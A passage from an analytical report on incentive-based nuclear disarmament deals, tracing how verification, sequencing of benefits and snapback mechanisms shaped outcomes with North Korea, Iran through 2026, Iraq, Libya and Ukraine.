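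Sixteen days later North Korea said that it would launch a satellite. American officials replied that they had warned its negotiators any such launch would jeopardise the deal, but the warning appeared in neither announcement. North Korea launched the rocket in April, and Washington suspended the food aid before the first shipment. As in 2008, a decisive term existed only in the negotiators' accounts of what they had told each other. This time the United States lost little when the deal failed, because it had not yet delivered anything.

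At their summit in Hanoi in February 2019, President Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un disagreed more directly about how much sanctions relief to exchange for which nuclear sites. Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted its main sanctions from 2016 and 2017. North Korea called this partial relief because it covered only the parts of five resolutions that harmed the civilian economy. The American side thought those parts provided most of the effective pressure, and that Yongbyon was only part of the programme because North Korea also enriched uranium elsewhere. Trump wanted more sites included, and the two left without an agreement. They might have tried a smaller exchange, such as one facility for a limited export quota, but each would have had to decide how much relief a single plant justified while the total number of plants was unknown.

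North Korea has since demanded more than any American government has been willing to give. Its officials often cite Libya, whose leader gave up his weapons programme and was later overthrown by rebels with Western air support. A law of September 2022 declared the country's nuclear status irreversible, and in September 2025 Kim said that he would talk to Washington only if it dropped its demand for denuclearisation. He also needs American relief less than his father did. Russia has bought North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on the North, and three months later it signed a mutual defence treaty with Pyongyang. Russia is now the kind of alternative supplier that weakens linkage in the formal models.

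### Why the deals failed

Many American officials blame North Korean cheating for the breakdowns of 2002 and 2008. North Korea did have an enrichment programme. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and specialists doubted that it could have built them so fast without years of earlier work. Cheating therefore explains the 2002 breakdown well, but it is a weaker explanation for 2008, when North Korea was carrying out most of the disablement it had promised and the open dispute was about what it had agreed to do next.

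North Korea, and some in Washington who disagree with its critics, blame slow delivery instead. The reactors were years late, and Wit (1999), writing while the freeze still held, counted funding shortfalls among the main threats to KEDO. But the deal broke down when deliveries were the best they had been. American spending through KEDO peaked at $90.5 million in 2002, and the reactor foundations went in two months before the confrontation. Late deliveries could still have persuaded Pyongyang years earlier to look for an alternative. Most accounts date Pakistan's help with centrifuges to the later 1990s, when the oil was also running late, so the order of events does not establish whether North Korea was hedging against American delay or had always meant to cheat.

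Postponing verification may help explain both breakdowns. In 2002 the full IAEA accounting was still years away, so there was no agreed procedure for investigating suspicions about enrichment. In 2008 the parties had begun to exchange benefits before agreeing how to check the declaration. But North Korea might not have accepted earlier verification, since in 1993 it had chosen a crisis over letting inspectors into two waste sites. Insisting on a full accounting would probably have meant no freeze, and the two large reactors could then have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Under the Agreed Framework they never operated. By that measure the agreement achieved more than its ending suggests, and postponing the accounting was defensible.

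The response to the breach is harder to defend. North Korea was receiving the oil in exchange for the plutonium freeze, and stopping it over enrichment gave Pyongyang a reason to end the only part of the deal that inspectors had verified. KEDO could have suspended work on the reactors, which were worth far more and were years from completion, and kept delivering oil for as long as the seals at Yongbyon stayed in place. North Korea might have expelled the inspectors anyway. But the oil cost roughly $60 million a year, and within months of the cut-off North Korea said it had reprocessed the spent fuel that the freeze had kept in storage.

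## Case history: Iran, 2013 to 2026

Negotiators with Iran, unlike those in the Six-Party Talks, agreed how to check compliance before Iran received any benefits. An interim deal in 2013 and a fuller one in 2015 listed what Iran had to do and provided benefits when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done it. Iran met these requirements, but the United States left the 2015 deal in 2018. In June 2026, during a war, the two governments signed a third agreement that put economic relief ahead of nuclear inspection, and it collapsed within about a month.

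The dispute was mainly about enrichment. Power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and bombs need about 90 percent. Iran, a member of the NPT, had built enrichment plants in secret at Natanz and later inside a mountain at Fordow. By 2013 it was enriching some uranium to nearly 20 percent, which takes most of the work needed to reach 90 percent. The UN Security Council had sanctioned Iran since 2006, and American and European measures in 2012 had sharply reduced its oil sales.

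### Frozen money in eight payments

In November 2013 Iran agreed to the Joint Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It ran for six months from 20 January 2014. Iran stopped producing near-20 percent uranium and stopped work on a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium. The six powers suspended some sanctions and gave Iran access to $4.2 billion of its own money frozen abroad.

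*White House* (2014), the official summary published by The Iran Primer, gives a date and a condition for each payment. Six payments of $550 million depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping its commitments. Two payments of $450 million depended on Iran diluting part of its near-20 percent stockpile. Iran received the first $450 million when the agency confirmed that half the dilution was done, and the second when it confirmed that all of it was. The last $550 million came on the final day. This schedule was far more precise than North Korea's "action for action".

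The interim deal did not unravel at the last tranche because the whole package was worth only $6 billion to $7 billion, while about $100 billion of Iran's foreign reserves remained blocked or restricted. Iran could access those reserves only through a larger agreement.

The deal also shortened the detection lag. Inspectors had been visiting Natanz and Fordow every few weeks, and now they could visit and review surveillance data daily. Visits to Arak went from about one every three months to at least one a month.

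In July 2014 the American government judged that Iran had carried out its commitments, according to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014). The IAEA had reached the same assessment, which matters because Washington had an interest in reporting success. The Arms Control Association also relied on the agency's reports to mark individual steps as completed. The parties extended the deal for four months and released another $2.8 billion, still at $700 million a month. American officials estimated that sanctions would cost Iran $15 billion in oil revenue over those four months, so Tehran had good reason not to settle for the interim terms.

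### The limits and calendar of the 2015 deal

After further extensions, the same governments and the European Union concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges at Natanz for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of that enriched uranium, and enrich none at Fordow. It would also rebuild the Arak reactor to a design that could not make weapons-grade plutonium.

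The American ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that the deal would remove 98 percent of Iran's enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). That would cut a stockpile large enough for ten bombs to a fraction of the amount needed for one. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce the material for a bomb, instead of two or three months.

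Inspections would continue after most of the limits expired. The IAEA would monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its main centrifuge parts for 20, making it hard to supply a secret plant. Iran would also apply the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency wider access to information and sites.

The parties tied their steps to named days:

| Day | Date | Trigger | What would follow |
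|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | 90 days after the Security Council endorsed the deal | The commitments take effect and Iran starts dismantling equipment |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | An IAEA report that Iran has finished a list of steps | The UN, the EU and the United States lift or stop applying most nuclear sanctions |
| Transition Day | 18 October 2023 at the latest | Eight years after Adoption Day, or an earlier IAEA finding that all Iran's nuclear material is in peaceful use | The EU ends further sanctions, the US administration asks Congress to end some, and Iran seeks to ratify the Additional Protocol |
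| Termination Day | 18 October 2025 | Ten years after Adoption Day, unless UN sanctions have returned | The Security Council closes the Iranian nuclear file |

Iran had to dismantle equipment before it received the main sanctions relief, so it took the risk of moving first. The UN Security Council reduced that risk in *Resolution 2231* (2015) by deciding in advance that its earlier sanctions resolutions would end when it received the IAEA's report. No government had to vote again, so none could withhold its vote to demand more after Iran had given up its equipment.

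*Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), the five-page IAEA report that triggered sanctions relief, lists the conditions Iran had met. Iran had removed the core vessel from the Arak reactor and filled the vessel's openings with concrete. It had put its surplus Natanz centrifuges in a storage hall under continuous monitoring. It had removed the rotors from one set of test centrifuges and injected epoxy resin into the pipes. It had no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and no more than 130 tonnes of heavy water.

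Inspectors could count, weigh or look at almost everything on the list, so there was little room for the kind of dispute that had ruined the North Korean talks. The agency's head later told its board that Implementation Day had occurred "as a result" of the report (IAEA).

### How snapback avoided a veto

The Security Council normally needs a new resolution to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto one. Western governments expected Russia or China to veto new sanctions on Iran, so the negotiators designed a process in which a veto could not stop the old sanctions from returning. Under Resolution 2231, any state in the deal could notify the Council that another was significantly failing to meet its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically.

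Russia therefore could not use its veto to block the return of sanctions, while the United States, Britain or France could each bring them back by vetoing the continuation of sanctions relief. To keep the Council from avoiding a vote, the resolution required the Council's president to submit a draft if no member had done so within ten days.

Under the 2015 deal, a complaint first went through a dispute process that could take about 35 days. With the Security Council's 30 days added, a complaint could restore the sanctions in a little over two months. That was fast by UN standards but still gave the parties time to negotiate.

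Snapback had two weaknesses as a penalty. First, a notification brought back every UN sanction, no matter how minor the breach. Iran had declared in the text of the deal that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, so a government that used snapback would probably end the agreement it was trying to enforce. Second, snapback worked only against Iran. If the other side failed to deliver sanctions relief, Iran's remedy was to complain and then stop keeping its own commitments.

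### An American withdrawal without an Iranian breach

For more than two years after Implementation Day, the IAEA reported that Iran was within the main limits. Iran exceeded the heavy-water limit twice in 2016, each time by less than a tonne, and corrected this both times. Under American law the president had to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that sanctions relief was still justified. President Trump certified this twice in 2017 but refused that October, saying that Iran's steps did not justify the relief. On 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States would leave the deal and restore its sanctions.

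Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. He also cited documents Israel had taken from a Tehran archive, but these mostly concerned weapons work from before the deal. Inspectors could not resolve his main objections, because those were about what the deal allowed and left out.

The deal's text gave Iran little protection against a later president reimposing sanctions. The American administration promised not to reimpose them, "acting consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". A footnote defined "government officials", for the United States, as senior officials of the administration. Neither phrase bound the next president, and the Senate had never approved the deal as a treaty.

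Iran had also received less than it expected while the relief was in force. Crude exports roughly doubled within a year, but banking did not recover. JD Supra noted in January 2016 that the EU and the UN ended most of their sanctions, while the United States made more limited changes to an older embargo. Most American banks still could not deal with Iran, so a European bank that routed a dollar payment through New York risked prosecution. The French bank BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions on Iran and other countries.

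In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry told European bankers that they were free to do legitimate business with Iran. HSBC's chief legal officer replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that the bank had no intention of doing so. Banks had been similarly unwilling to handle North Korea's money in Macau. No inspectorate was reporting on whether Iran received the deal's economic benefits, and no schedule set how much trade it should have received by when.

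### Iran's breaches and the return of UN sanctions

Iran kept to the limits for another year while the European governments looked for ways to replace the lost trade. The payment channel they set up did not complete its first transaction, for medical goods, until March 2020.

From May 2019 Iran withdrew from its commitments in steps, usually about 60 days apart, and announced each in advance. It exceeded the 300-kilogram and 3.67 percent limits in July 2019, resumed enrichment at Fordow that November, and dropped its limit on centrifuge numbers in January 2020. At first it left the inspectors in place and said it would reverse the steps if it regained sanctions relief. It went much further in 2021, when it enriched to 20 percent in January, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February, and reached 60 percent in April.

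Iran's early steps were a reasonable response by a weaker party to a broken promise, since each was small, public and reversible. The later steps were harder to undo because engineers keep the knowledge they gain from running advanced centrifuges. In October 2023, on what should have been Transition Day, the European governments cited these breaches and kept the sanctions they had promised to lift.

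The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. It argued, correctly, that Resolution 2231 still listed it by name as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members nevertheless rejected its right to use snapback, and the Council's president declined to act. Snapback was designed to prevent a veto, but it still depended on the Council accepting that the state invoking it was entitled to do so.

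Britain, France and Germany had the right to restore UN sanctions on Iran, but it would expire on Termination Day, which was approaching. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day war, and Iran shut inspectors out of the damaged plants. On 28 August the three governments invoked their right by notifying the Security Council. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington.

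The threat had some effect. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but the Europeans considered this too little. A resolution to continue the relief won only four votes on 19 September, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, three weeks before they would have expired permanently. Iran cancelled the inspection arrangement in November.

Snapback thus restored UN sanctions as its designers had intended, but it achieved little. American sanctions had already done most of the economic damage, and China was buying most of Iran's oil despite them. Russia and China also refused to recognise the restored UN sanctions. Iran had promised to allow inspections because of the threat of snapback, so it no longer had that reason to keep its promise once the sanctions returned.

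The National points out that ending the restored sanctions now requires the approval of all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of them can keep the sanctions in force.

### The memorandum of June 2026

On 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were still in talks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet from the Persian Gulf that carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. The parties reached a ceasefire on 8 April, and the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports mid-month.

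In June the two governments agreed a 14-point memorandum. Sources disagree about the signing date, apparently because there was more than one signature. Treene, Liptak and Salem report in *US releases official agreement with Iran* that Trump, Vice President JD Vance and the speaker of Iran's parliament signed digitally on 14 June, and Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) gives the same date. The Greek site News.gr reports that the two presidents signed remotely on the evening of 17 June, with Trump at Versailles. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) gives 18 June, which fits a 60-day negotiating period that ended on 17 August.

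On 12 June a senior American official had described a deal much like the earlier ones. "The Iranians don't get anything upon the signing," the official told reporters, according to IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026). Iran would earn one reward for handing over nuclear material and another for dismantling facilities, and would receive each only after verification.

The text Washington released five days later put the steps in a different order. It required the United States to issue waivers for Iranian oil exports "immediately upon the signing". Iran promised to maintain the status quo in its nuclear programme and agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, but the memorandum left the method and schedule for a final deal. It set no date for inspectors to return. It provided for "an executive mechanism" to monitor compliance without specifying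 who would run it or what they would check.

American officials played down these gaps. They told CNN that the memorandum was a political document and that Iran had made important nuclear commitments through private channels. Washington had made a similar claim in 2008 about a North Korean commitment on sampling.

On 22 June, after the first talks in Switzerland, the US Treasury issued its waiver. It allowed Iran to produce, sell and deliver oil and petrochemicals until 21 August and to be paid in dollars, according to IANS's *US Eases Iran Oil Sanctions Amid Talks* (2026). Vance said Tehran had agreed to let nuclear inspectors in. Iran's foreign ministry said it had not yet discussed nuclear issues or made any new commitment, The Citizen reported. By the next day Tehran had explicitly rejected access to the bombed sites, according to AFP's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear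 Sites* (2026).

The two sides also disagreed about Iran's frozen money. The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Washington tied the money's release to future commitments, while Tehran said it had already received some of it. Vance described a plan to let Iran spend the funds on American corn, soy and wheat, but Iran's central bank governor denied that Iran had to buy them.

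The waiver was still a defensible trade, because Iran was reopening the strait in return. Tanker traffic began to pick up the same day, which anyone with ship-tracking data could check without an inspector. The waiver was also temporary and easy to cancel, so Washington risked letting Iran earn only a few weeks of oil revenue. But the administration had presented the waiver as a reward for nuclear compliance, when it was actually given in exchange for reopening the strait.

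### From tankers to the nuclear talks

The memorandum left management of the strait to talks between Iran and Oman. Iran wanted ships to register with it, and attacked some that used a route near Oman under American military protection. On 7 July, after attackers struck three tankers, the Treasury revoked the waiver. *US revokes Iran oil waiver* (Gulf Times, 2026) quotes an American official calling the memorandum "entirely performance-based". American forces struck Iran in the same round of retaliation (Raufoglu, *US Strikes Iran, Revokes Oil License As Cease-Fire Wobbles*).

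The waiver had lasted 15 of its 60 days. Iran had opened talks with Japanese companies about oil sales, but prospective buyers wanted a longer waiver and assurances about the safety of ships. Like the European banks after 2016, the buyers had to judge whether the relief would outlast their contracts.

Revoking the waiver also undercut the nuclear negotiations. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum made talks on a final deal depend on both sides continuing to carry out five other paragraphs, which covered the ceasefire, the blockade, the strait, the oil waivers and the frozen funds. A failure on any of these gave Iran grounds to stop discussing its uranium, whereas the Six-Party Talks had tried to keep their subjects separate.

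The memorandum tied the lifting of the American blockade to the recovery of shipping, with the two to proceed in proportion, so Washington could have responded more narrowly by slowing the lifting and leaving the oil waiver alone. The waiver would have been worth little to Iran, however, if its ports were closing. Restraint probably would not have saved the agreement anyway, because the two governments were already shooting at each other.

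The United States reimposed the full blockade on 15 July, and Iran announced it was withdrawing from the memorandum, NDTV reported. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without an extension. By then the parties had broken nearly all 14 points, according to a *New York Times* analysis cited by The Indian Express (2026).

### No inspectors at the bombed sites

In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years. The agency reported on 13 November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power reactor, which the strikes had not damaged.

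The most worrying gap in verification concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the IAEA last accounted for in June 2025. If Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. Iran's stockpile before the 2015 deal was also enough for about ten bombs, but it was mostly low-enriched and needed far more enrichment. In March 2026 the IAEA's head said about half of the 60 percent material was probably still in tunnels near Isfahan.

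Four Western governments told the IAEA's board in November that there was no technical obstacle to inspecting the damaged sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's objections are political. Its nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Tehran has ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends and wants to discuss its nuclear programme only then (AFP, *'Break the blockade'*).

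In September negotiators in New York explored a phased deal to reopen the strait in exchange for lifting the blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). Iran has since offered to reopen the strait within two days in return for an end to the blockade, the oil sanctions and the war. But on 1 December Trump said the United States was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape or form". One reason may be that Iran's main source of leverage has weakened. IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reports that Gulf producers exported about 80 percent of their pre-war volume in November, much of it in convoys under American protection.

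Iran is under severe pressure, with consumer prices up 85.8 percent in the year to late November. Yet on 5 December its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the sanctions were worth enduring for the sake of independence, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran's FM acknowledges costly impact of US sanctions*. He also said the June memorandum could still serve as a basis for talks.

### What inspection could not fix

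Between 2014 and 2018, inspectors settled whether Iran had completed its steps, as the negotiators intended, so the parties could release money and lift sanctions without arguing about the facts. After the deal began to fail, the agency measured each of Iran's breaches as it happened. The world knows about the 440.9 kilograms only because inspectors were still measuring the stockpile in 2025.

Inspectors monitored only Iran's compliance with the deal. The case clearly illustrates the theoretical problem of making both sides' promises credible, because the United States withdrew even though Iran had complied. Iran had some protection because it had stored most of its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them, and could restart them if sanctions relief stopped. This did not deter Washington, perhaps because Iran's response would build up over years, while American sanctions hurt within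 months.

A better deal might have put more of the benefit outside the giver's control, such as by paying frozen money into an account in a third country that released it automatically on an IAEA report. It could also have set targets for banking and trade and assigned someone to report on them. Neither change would have bound a future president, but they would have made leaving less attractive and shown earlier that Iran was not getting what it had expected.

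The bombing created another problem that the 2015 deal did not have to solve. Iran argues that its facilities were under IAEA supervision when the United States and Israel attacked them. If inspectors now confirmed where the remaining uranium is stored, they would in effect be identifying a target for another attack. This is an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's security requirement.

Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal adviser, told The National that the delay could have a less innocent reason: Iran may want to divert some of the material. Either motive would lead Iran to keep inspectors out, so outsiders cannot infer the motive from the refusal alone. The IAEA has proposed gradual steps towards access. Iran could accept these more easily with a credible promise not to bomb what the inspectors find, and only the United States and Israel can make that promise.

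## Case histories: Iraq, Libya and Ukraine

Iraq, Libya and Ukraine each gave up weapons under terms that linked disarmament to a benefit, and in each case a government that had helped set those terms later attacked the country. Libya and Ukraine negotiated their terms, but Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept the Security Council's demands.

| | Iraq | Libya | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state had to give up | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes; missiles with a range over 150 km | Chemical and nuclear weapons programmes; longer-range missiles | About 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, with their missiles and bombers |
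| What it would receive | An end to the ban on its exports | An end to American sanctions | Reactor fuel, debt relief, dismantling aid and security assurances |
| Who judged compliance | UN inspectors reported and the Security Council decided | American and British teams, the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate | Russia and Ukraine, each checking the other's deliveries |
| When the benefit came | Never, under the original terms | In steps from 2004 to 2006 | Alongside the warheads, from 1994 to 1996 |
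| What followed | Invasion in 2003 | A NATO air campaign in 2011 | Annexation of Crimea in 2014, full-scale invasion in 2022 |

### Iraq: the embargo that disarmament could not end

An American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in February 1991. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) set the ceasefire terms and gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its banned weapons, which it then had to surrender or destroy under international supervision. The IAEA would inspect nuclear work, and a new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect everything else. UNSCOM could also choose undeclared sites for inspection.

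As an inducement, paragraph 22 provided that the ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would end once the Council had approved a plan to compensate victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps. The drafters expected disarmament to be quick and allowed 45 days to draw up an inspection plan and another 45 for Iraq to hand over its weapons.

Even if the inspectors reported favourably, the Security Council still had to agree before Iraq got relief. Washington could therefore hold up relief by withholding its agreement, whereas under the 2015 Iran deal an IAEA report ended the UN sanctions without a further vote. The test for lifting the ban on selling most goods to Iraq was even looser. The Council would review the ban every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", which no inspector could certify.

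American leaders soon said that disarmament would not be enough to end the sanctions. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that he did not want them lifted while Saddam Hussein remained in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the argument that they should end if Iraq complied on weapons, and President Clinton said they would stay in place as long as Saddam did. That left Iraq with little reason to comply, since Saddam was not going to give up power in exchange for oil sales.

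These statements do not explain why Iraq began cheating, since its first declarations, in April 1991, already hid its biological weapons and most of its nuclear programme. Their effect is easier to see later. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had refused for two years, in the hope that the Council would apply paragraph 22. In October 1998 the United States opposed a Council commitment to end the oil embargo if Iraq complied. The next day Iraq stopped all cooperation with UNSCOM, although it had been restricting inspections since August.

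The inspectors nevertheless achieved a great deal. Under UNSCOM's supervision Iraq destroyed 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA had removed the last weapons-usable nuclear material by early 1994. Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme until inspectors found that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. It admitted the programme in 1995, and in 1996 UNSCOM had the main production plant, Al Hakam, demolished. The inspectors succeeded through wide rights of access, foreign intelligence and the threat of force, with little help from the promised reward.

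Inspectors could not confirm that Iraq had no banned weapons left, partly because it had secretly destroyed many in 1991 without keeping full records. Inspectors who find a pit of broken casings can't easily tell how many intact ones are elsewhere. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search team found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had therefore come much closer to compliance than most governments believed, but it could not prove that it had disarmed.

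The Council did offer smaller inducements. In August 1991 it agreed to allow limited oil sales and set aside 30 percent of Iraq's oil exports for compensation, according to *Security Council permits limited oil sales by Iraq, sets compensation payment rate*. Iraq refused the terms and did not resume large-scale exports until December 1996, under a programme that let it sell oil to buy food and medicine. These sales relieved a humanitarian crisis but left the Council with less to offer in return for disarmament.

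UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Within weeks American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Such spying is the danger that Coe and Vaynman's security requirement describes, and it gave Iraq a better excuse for its obstruction. New inspectors entered in November 2002 under the threat of invasion. By early March 2003 the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the invasion began that month. The Council lifted the trade sanctions in May, after Saddam had fallen, so they ended on Bush's condition and paragraph 22 never took effect.

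### Libya: equipment out, sanctions off

Libya had been under UN sanctions since 1992 for failing to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The United States had imposed its own sanctions earlier. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on Libya's negotiations, attributes much of their later success to a change in 1998, when Washington and London tied the UN sanctions to Lockerbie and the American ones to weapons. Libya could then settle one dispute and see whether it received the promised relief. It handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions at once. Carnegie Endowment (2004) notes that the American sanctions remained in place.

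Libya began secret talks on weapons with American and British intelligence officers in 2003. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, feared that a confession would give the United States a pretext to attack. In October the American and British governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for enrichment centrifuges to Libya and told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it. In November they gave Libya a recording of its nuclear chief discussing purchases with A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology. Libya admitted more after each disclosure.

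Tobey, in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, argues that such intelligence persuaded the Libyans they were unlikely to succeed against opponents who were so well informed. Gaddafi's son Seif said that the discreet handling of the ship had also reassured his father. Intelligence thus partly served as verification before any agreement was in place.

On 19 December 2003 Libya renounced its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes and invited inspectors in. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* (2018) and the Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* (2006) record the exchange that followed:

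| Date | Libya's steps | American steps |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2004 | Gives up nuclear weapon designs and about 25 tonnes of documents and components | Lifts the travel ban and lets companies discuss a return |
| March–April 2004 | Ships out over 1,000 tons of centrifuge and missile parts and gives up 13 to 17 kg of highly enriched uranium (sources differ); destroys over 3,300 empty chemical bombs | Permits most trade |
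| May–September 2004 | Files further nuclear declarations and gives the IAEA access to the sites it requests | Opens a liaison office, ends most remaining sanctions and releases $1.3 billion in frozen assets |
| May–June 2006 | Gives assurances that it will not support terrorism | Restores full diplomatic relations and removes Libya from its terrorism list |

American teams removed the most sensitive items first, so Libya lost most of its bargaining power within about three months. The United States kept delivering what it had promised anyway. One reason may be that Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, wanted to show other governments that disarmament would bring benefits. A government that hopes to make similar deals elsewhere has a reason to keep its promises even when the recipient can no longer punish it for breaking them.

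It remained unclear what Washington still owed. Neither government had publicly promised more than better relations, according to Arms Control Today's *Details Bedevil Libyan Grand Bargain*, and in 2007 Libya's ambassador complained that "many promises were not met". He wanted help with desalination, visas and the cost of destroying weapons. Libya was also behind on its side. It still had about 1,000 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate and a stock of Scud-B missiles, and the agreed annual missile checks had not taken place.

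Verification in Libya was also incomplete. In September 2004 an American official told Congress that it was "essentially complete". In November 2011 the government that replaced Gaddafi's reported what appeared to be two undeclared chemical stockpiles, and international inspectors came to examine them the following January. Removing a centrifuge does not show what else the owner has kept.

### Did the Iraq war persuade Gaddafi?

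President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's disarmament. Cheney stressed that Gaddafi had come forward five days after American troops captured Saddam. Martin Indyk, who led talks with Libya under Clinton, replied that Libyan disarmament had not required a war. Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* sets out these rival claims. Bush, Cheney and Indyk were each defending their own administration's record, and Bush and Cheney were also seeking re-election.

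Cheney's timing is misleading. Libya had approached British intelligence in early March 2003, before the invasion, and had let in foreign experts in October and early December. *They Will Laugh at Us* reports that Saddam's capture made Gaddafi hesitate, and that Blair had to telephone him to save the agreement. Fear of war may still have prompted the March approach, though, because the invasion was widely expected by then.

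In May 1999 Libyan officials offered to give up their chemical weapons, but Washington insisted on settling Lockerbie first. Indyk's account also omits that Libya then went on buying nuclear equipment and in 2000 ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges. The earlier talks had opened a channel but had not stopped the nuclear programme.

Jentleson and Whytock attribute the deal to a balance of credible force and diplomacy, together with Libya's economic and political vulnerability. They also think it mattered that Washington sought to change Libya's policy rather than its regime. Their explanation fits the dates better than either politician's. Sanctions gave Libya a lasting reason to want a deal, and the prospect of war may have hastened it. Mehta's finding that rewards work best when combined with pressure is consistent with this explanation, but one case is not enough to determine how much each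 contributed.

### Ukraine: warheads for reactor fuel

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with more strategic nuclear warheads than Britain, France and China combined. According to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), Ukraine wanted protection for its borders, payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling, and acceptable conditions for destroying the weapons before it gave them up. Talks with Russia alone produced a deal in September 1993 that collapsed almost immediately, and the United States then became more directly involved.

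The presidents of the United States, Ukraine and Russia signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (Clinton, Kravchuk and Yeltsin, 1994) in Moscow. Within ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The remaining warheads and fuel would follow over the same period as each other. Russia lacked the money to start making the fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million against existing purchases of Russian uranium. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling missiles, bombers and silos.

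Two terms were too sensitive to publish. Ukraine was willing to commit to a final date, 1 June 1996, but its president did not want parliament to see how soon that was. Russia was willing to compensate Ukraine for shorter-range nuclear weapons removed in 1992, but feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. The Ukrainian and Russian presidents put these commitments in private letters, and Clinton wrote a third letter confirming that he had received them. The terms were secret, but they were written down and a third party had a copy, unlike the secret, unwritten understandings that later helped to wreck the North Korean deals of 2008 and 2012.

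Within weeks Russia and Ukraine agreed on monthly schedules for delivering warheads and fuel, so neither side had to deliver much before the other did. They also agreed on a debt write-off of $400 million to $520 million for the shorter-range weapons. Ukrainian experts could monitor the dismantling in Russia to make sure the warheads were not reused, which meant that the state giving up its weapons did much of the inspecting.

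The first 60 warheads left in March 1994, and Ukraine reported its first fuel deliveries in April. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt write-off threatened to stop the final shipments, the stage at which the theory of tranches predicts trouble. The two governments settled it, probably in part because Ukraine still had more to gain, and the last two trains left on 31 May, a day early. A White House fact sheet of June 1996, reproduced with the US Department of State's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994), puts planned American dismantling aid at almost $400 million, more than twice the promised minimum. Ukraine did not destroy its last missile silo until 2001.

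Ukraine's security assurances had no such mechanism. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and to refrain from force and economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek Security Council action if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about their commitments.

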